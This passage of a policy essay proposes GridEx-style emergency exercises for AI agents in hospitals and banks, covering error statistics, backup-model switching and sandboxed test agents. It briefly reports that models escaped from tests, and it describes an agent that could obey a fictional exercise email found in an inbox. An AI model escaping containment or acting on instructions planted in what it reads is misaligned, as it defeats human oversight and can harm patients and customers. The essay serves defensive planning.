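The first measure matters because one company may see too few errors to recognise a pattern. Suppose a hospital's agents carry out 200 long tasks a day and normally make a serious error in one task out of every thousand, and the faulty update triples that rate. The hospital would then expect about four serious errors a week instead of 1.4, but even without the update it would see four or more in roughly one week out of 20. If 50 such hospitals combined their figures, the expected total would rise from 10 errors a day to 30, and they would probably notice within a day.

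Players might try to score well on this measure by blaming a common cause for every fault. The planners could discourage this by including some unrelated faults, such as an employee's typing error, and counting the false alarms.

The share of deployers able to switch to a backup model should be measured in a live test, because plans can be misleading. Imagine that 30 out of 40 deployers have a backup model on paper. In the exercise, 18 switch within four hours, but only 12 of their backups pass the test cases. The true share is 30 per cent, compared with 75 per cent on paper.

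Even that figure could be too optimistic if all the deployers switched providers on the same day. Suppose the faulty developer handles 60 per cent of all agents' work and its main rival handles 30 per cent. If the rival can increase its output by a fifth, it can take on another 6 per cent of the total, or a tenth of the displaced work. Grid operators plan for the loss of their largest generator, and an AI exercise could show whether anyone has made similar plans for the loss of the largest model provider.

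Stopping agents quickly can do harm. For example, a hospital might stop all its agents in five minutes and then lose track of its prescriptions. The organisers should therefore also record how much essential work staff completed by hand.

### Running real agents

An AI company can copy an agent, give it fictional patient records and let it fail, whereas GridEx can't black out a real city. Planners could test a faulty update on the copy a thousand times to measure how often the agent skips an allergy check. They could also replace GridEx's scripted attackers with an AI attacker that chooses its own methods.

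The agents have to stay inside the test environment, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently escaped from tests. CNAS (2026) notes that the breach of Hugging Face did limited damage, but that the next incident might do more. An exercise environment should therefore have no internet connection and no working passwords, and someone should watch the agents and be able to shut everything down.

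Exercise messages can cause accidents too. If a planner e-mails a hospital employee a fictional order to cancel all deliveries, an AI agent that reads the employee's inbox might carry it out. Writing "exercise" in the subject line may alert the employee without stopping the agent. It would be safer to send exercise messages through separate accounts that no agent doing real work can read.

AI models would also be cheap substitutes for human players, but they may not behave as people would. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that we don't yet know why AI players escalate. Similarly, if AI models played the bank's managers in an exercise, organisers couldn't tell whether a surprising decision revealed a weakness in the bank's plan or a quirk of the model.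 In an exercise, people should make any decision that would fall to them in a real emergency.

### Frequent changes and no obvious organiser

A large power transformer can stay in service for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model several times between one GridEx and the next. PJM froze its injects seven weeks before the 2025 exercise, and even in that time a new model could make some injects obsolete. Planners could partly avoid this by describing the failure in general terms, such as "the agent skips a step in long tasks", and choosing the model shortly before play.

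Companies would also need to practise more often than every two years. A full exercise every few months would take too much staff time, but In-Q-Tel has a 60-minute tabletop format for AI risks, and a deployer could test its ability to stop an agent in an afternoon. A sensible schedule would be short drills every quarter and after any major change of model, with a larger joint exercise once a year.

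It is less clear who would organise the joint exercise. The E-ISAC and the reliability coordinators can bring utilities together for GridEx, but no organisation has a similar position in AI. The Frontier Model Forum's members are all large developers, the alliance behind SAFE lacks OpenAI and Anthropic, and CISA is short of staff. The law firm Spencer Fane describes the government's planned AI-ISAC as voluntary.

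Customers could put some of the pressure on AI developers to take part. The ISACs for banks and hospitals could organise an exercise together and invite the developers and cloud hosts that their members pay. Large banks could also write participation into their contracts. A developer might ignore an invitation from a new organisation with no powers, but would find it harder to refuse several of its biggest customers. This approach would probably leave out small companies and anyone running a downloaded model, so the first exercise would cover only part of the ecosystem.

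### Theatre and exposed weaknesses

Exercises can make companies look more prepared than they are. A developer could spend a day in an exercise with officials, say publicly that it had learned from it, and change nothing. The choice of scenario can add to this problem, particularly if participants only have to manage public opinion and don't have to repair anything.

Measures reduce this risk only if companies can't prepare for them too narrowly. A bank that knows it will have to switch its customer service agent to another model may perfect that switch and neglect the agent that approves payments, so the organisers should choose the task on the day of the drill. They could publish the typical results without naming companies, then see whether a similar test six months later goes better.

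Exercises could also reveal weaknesses to attackers. A list of hospitals that can't stop their agents would be valuable to criminals, and a record of successful attacks on a connector would be even more dangerous. As in GridEx, local planners should keep the details to themselves. If players found a serious flaw, they should tell the company that could fix it before telling the whole group. Regulators and opponents in court might also demand the records, so lawyers may discourage a company from testing the systems it is most worried about.

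Keeping an exercise secret makes it less useful to everyone who didn't take part. The organisers could publish the scenario afterwards, as CISA did with its first scenario, so that other companies could try it. Attackers might learn something from it, but they can look for these weaknesses without an exercise. A company that avoids testing its agents is less likely to fix their weaknesses before attackers find them.
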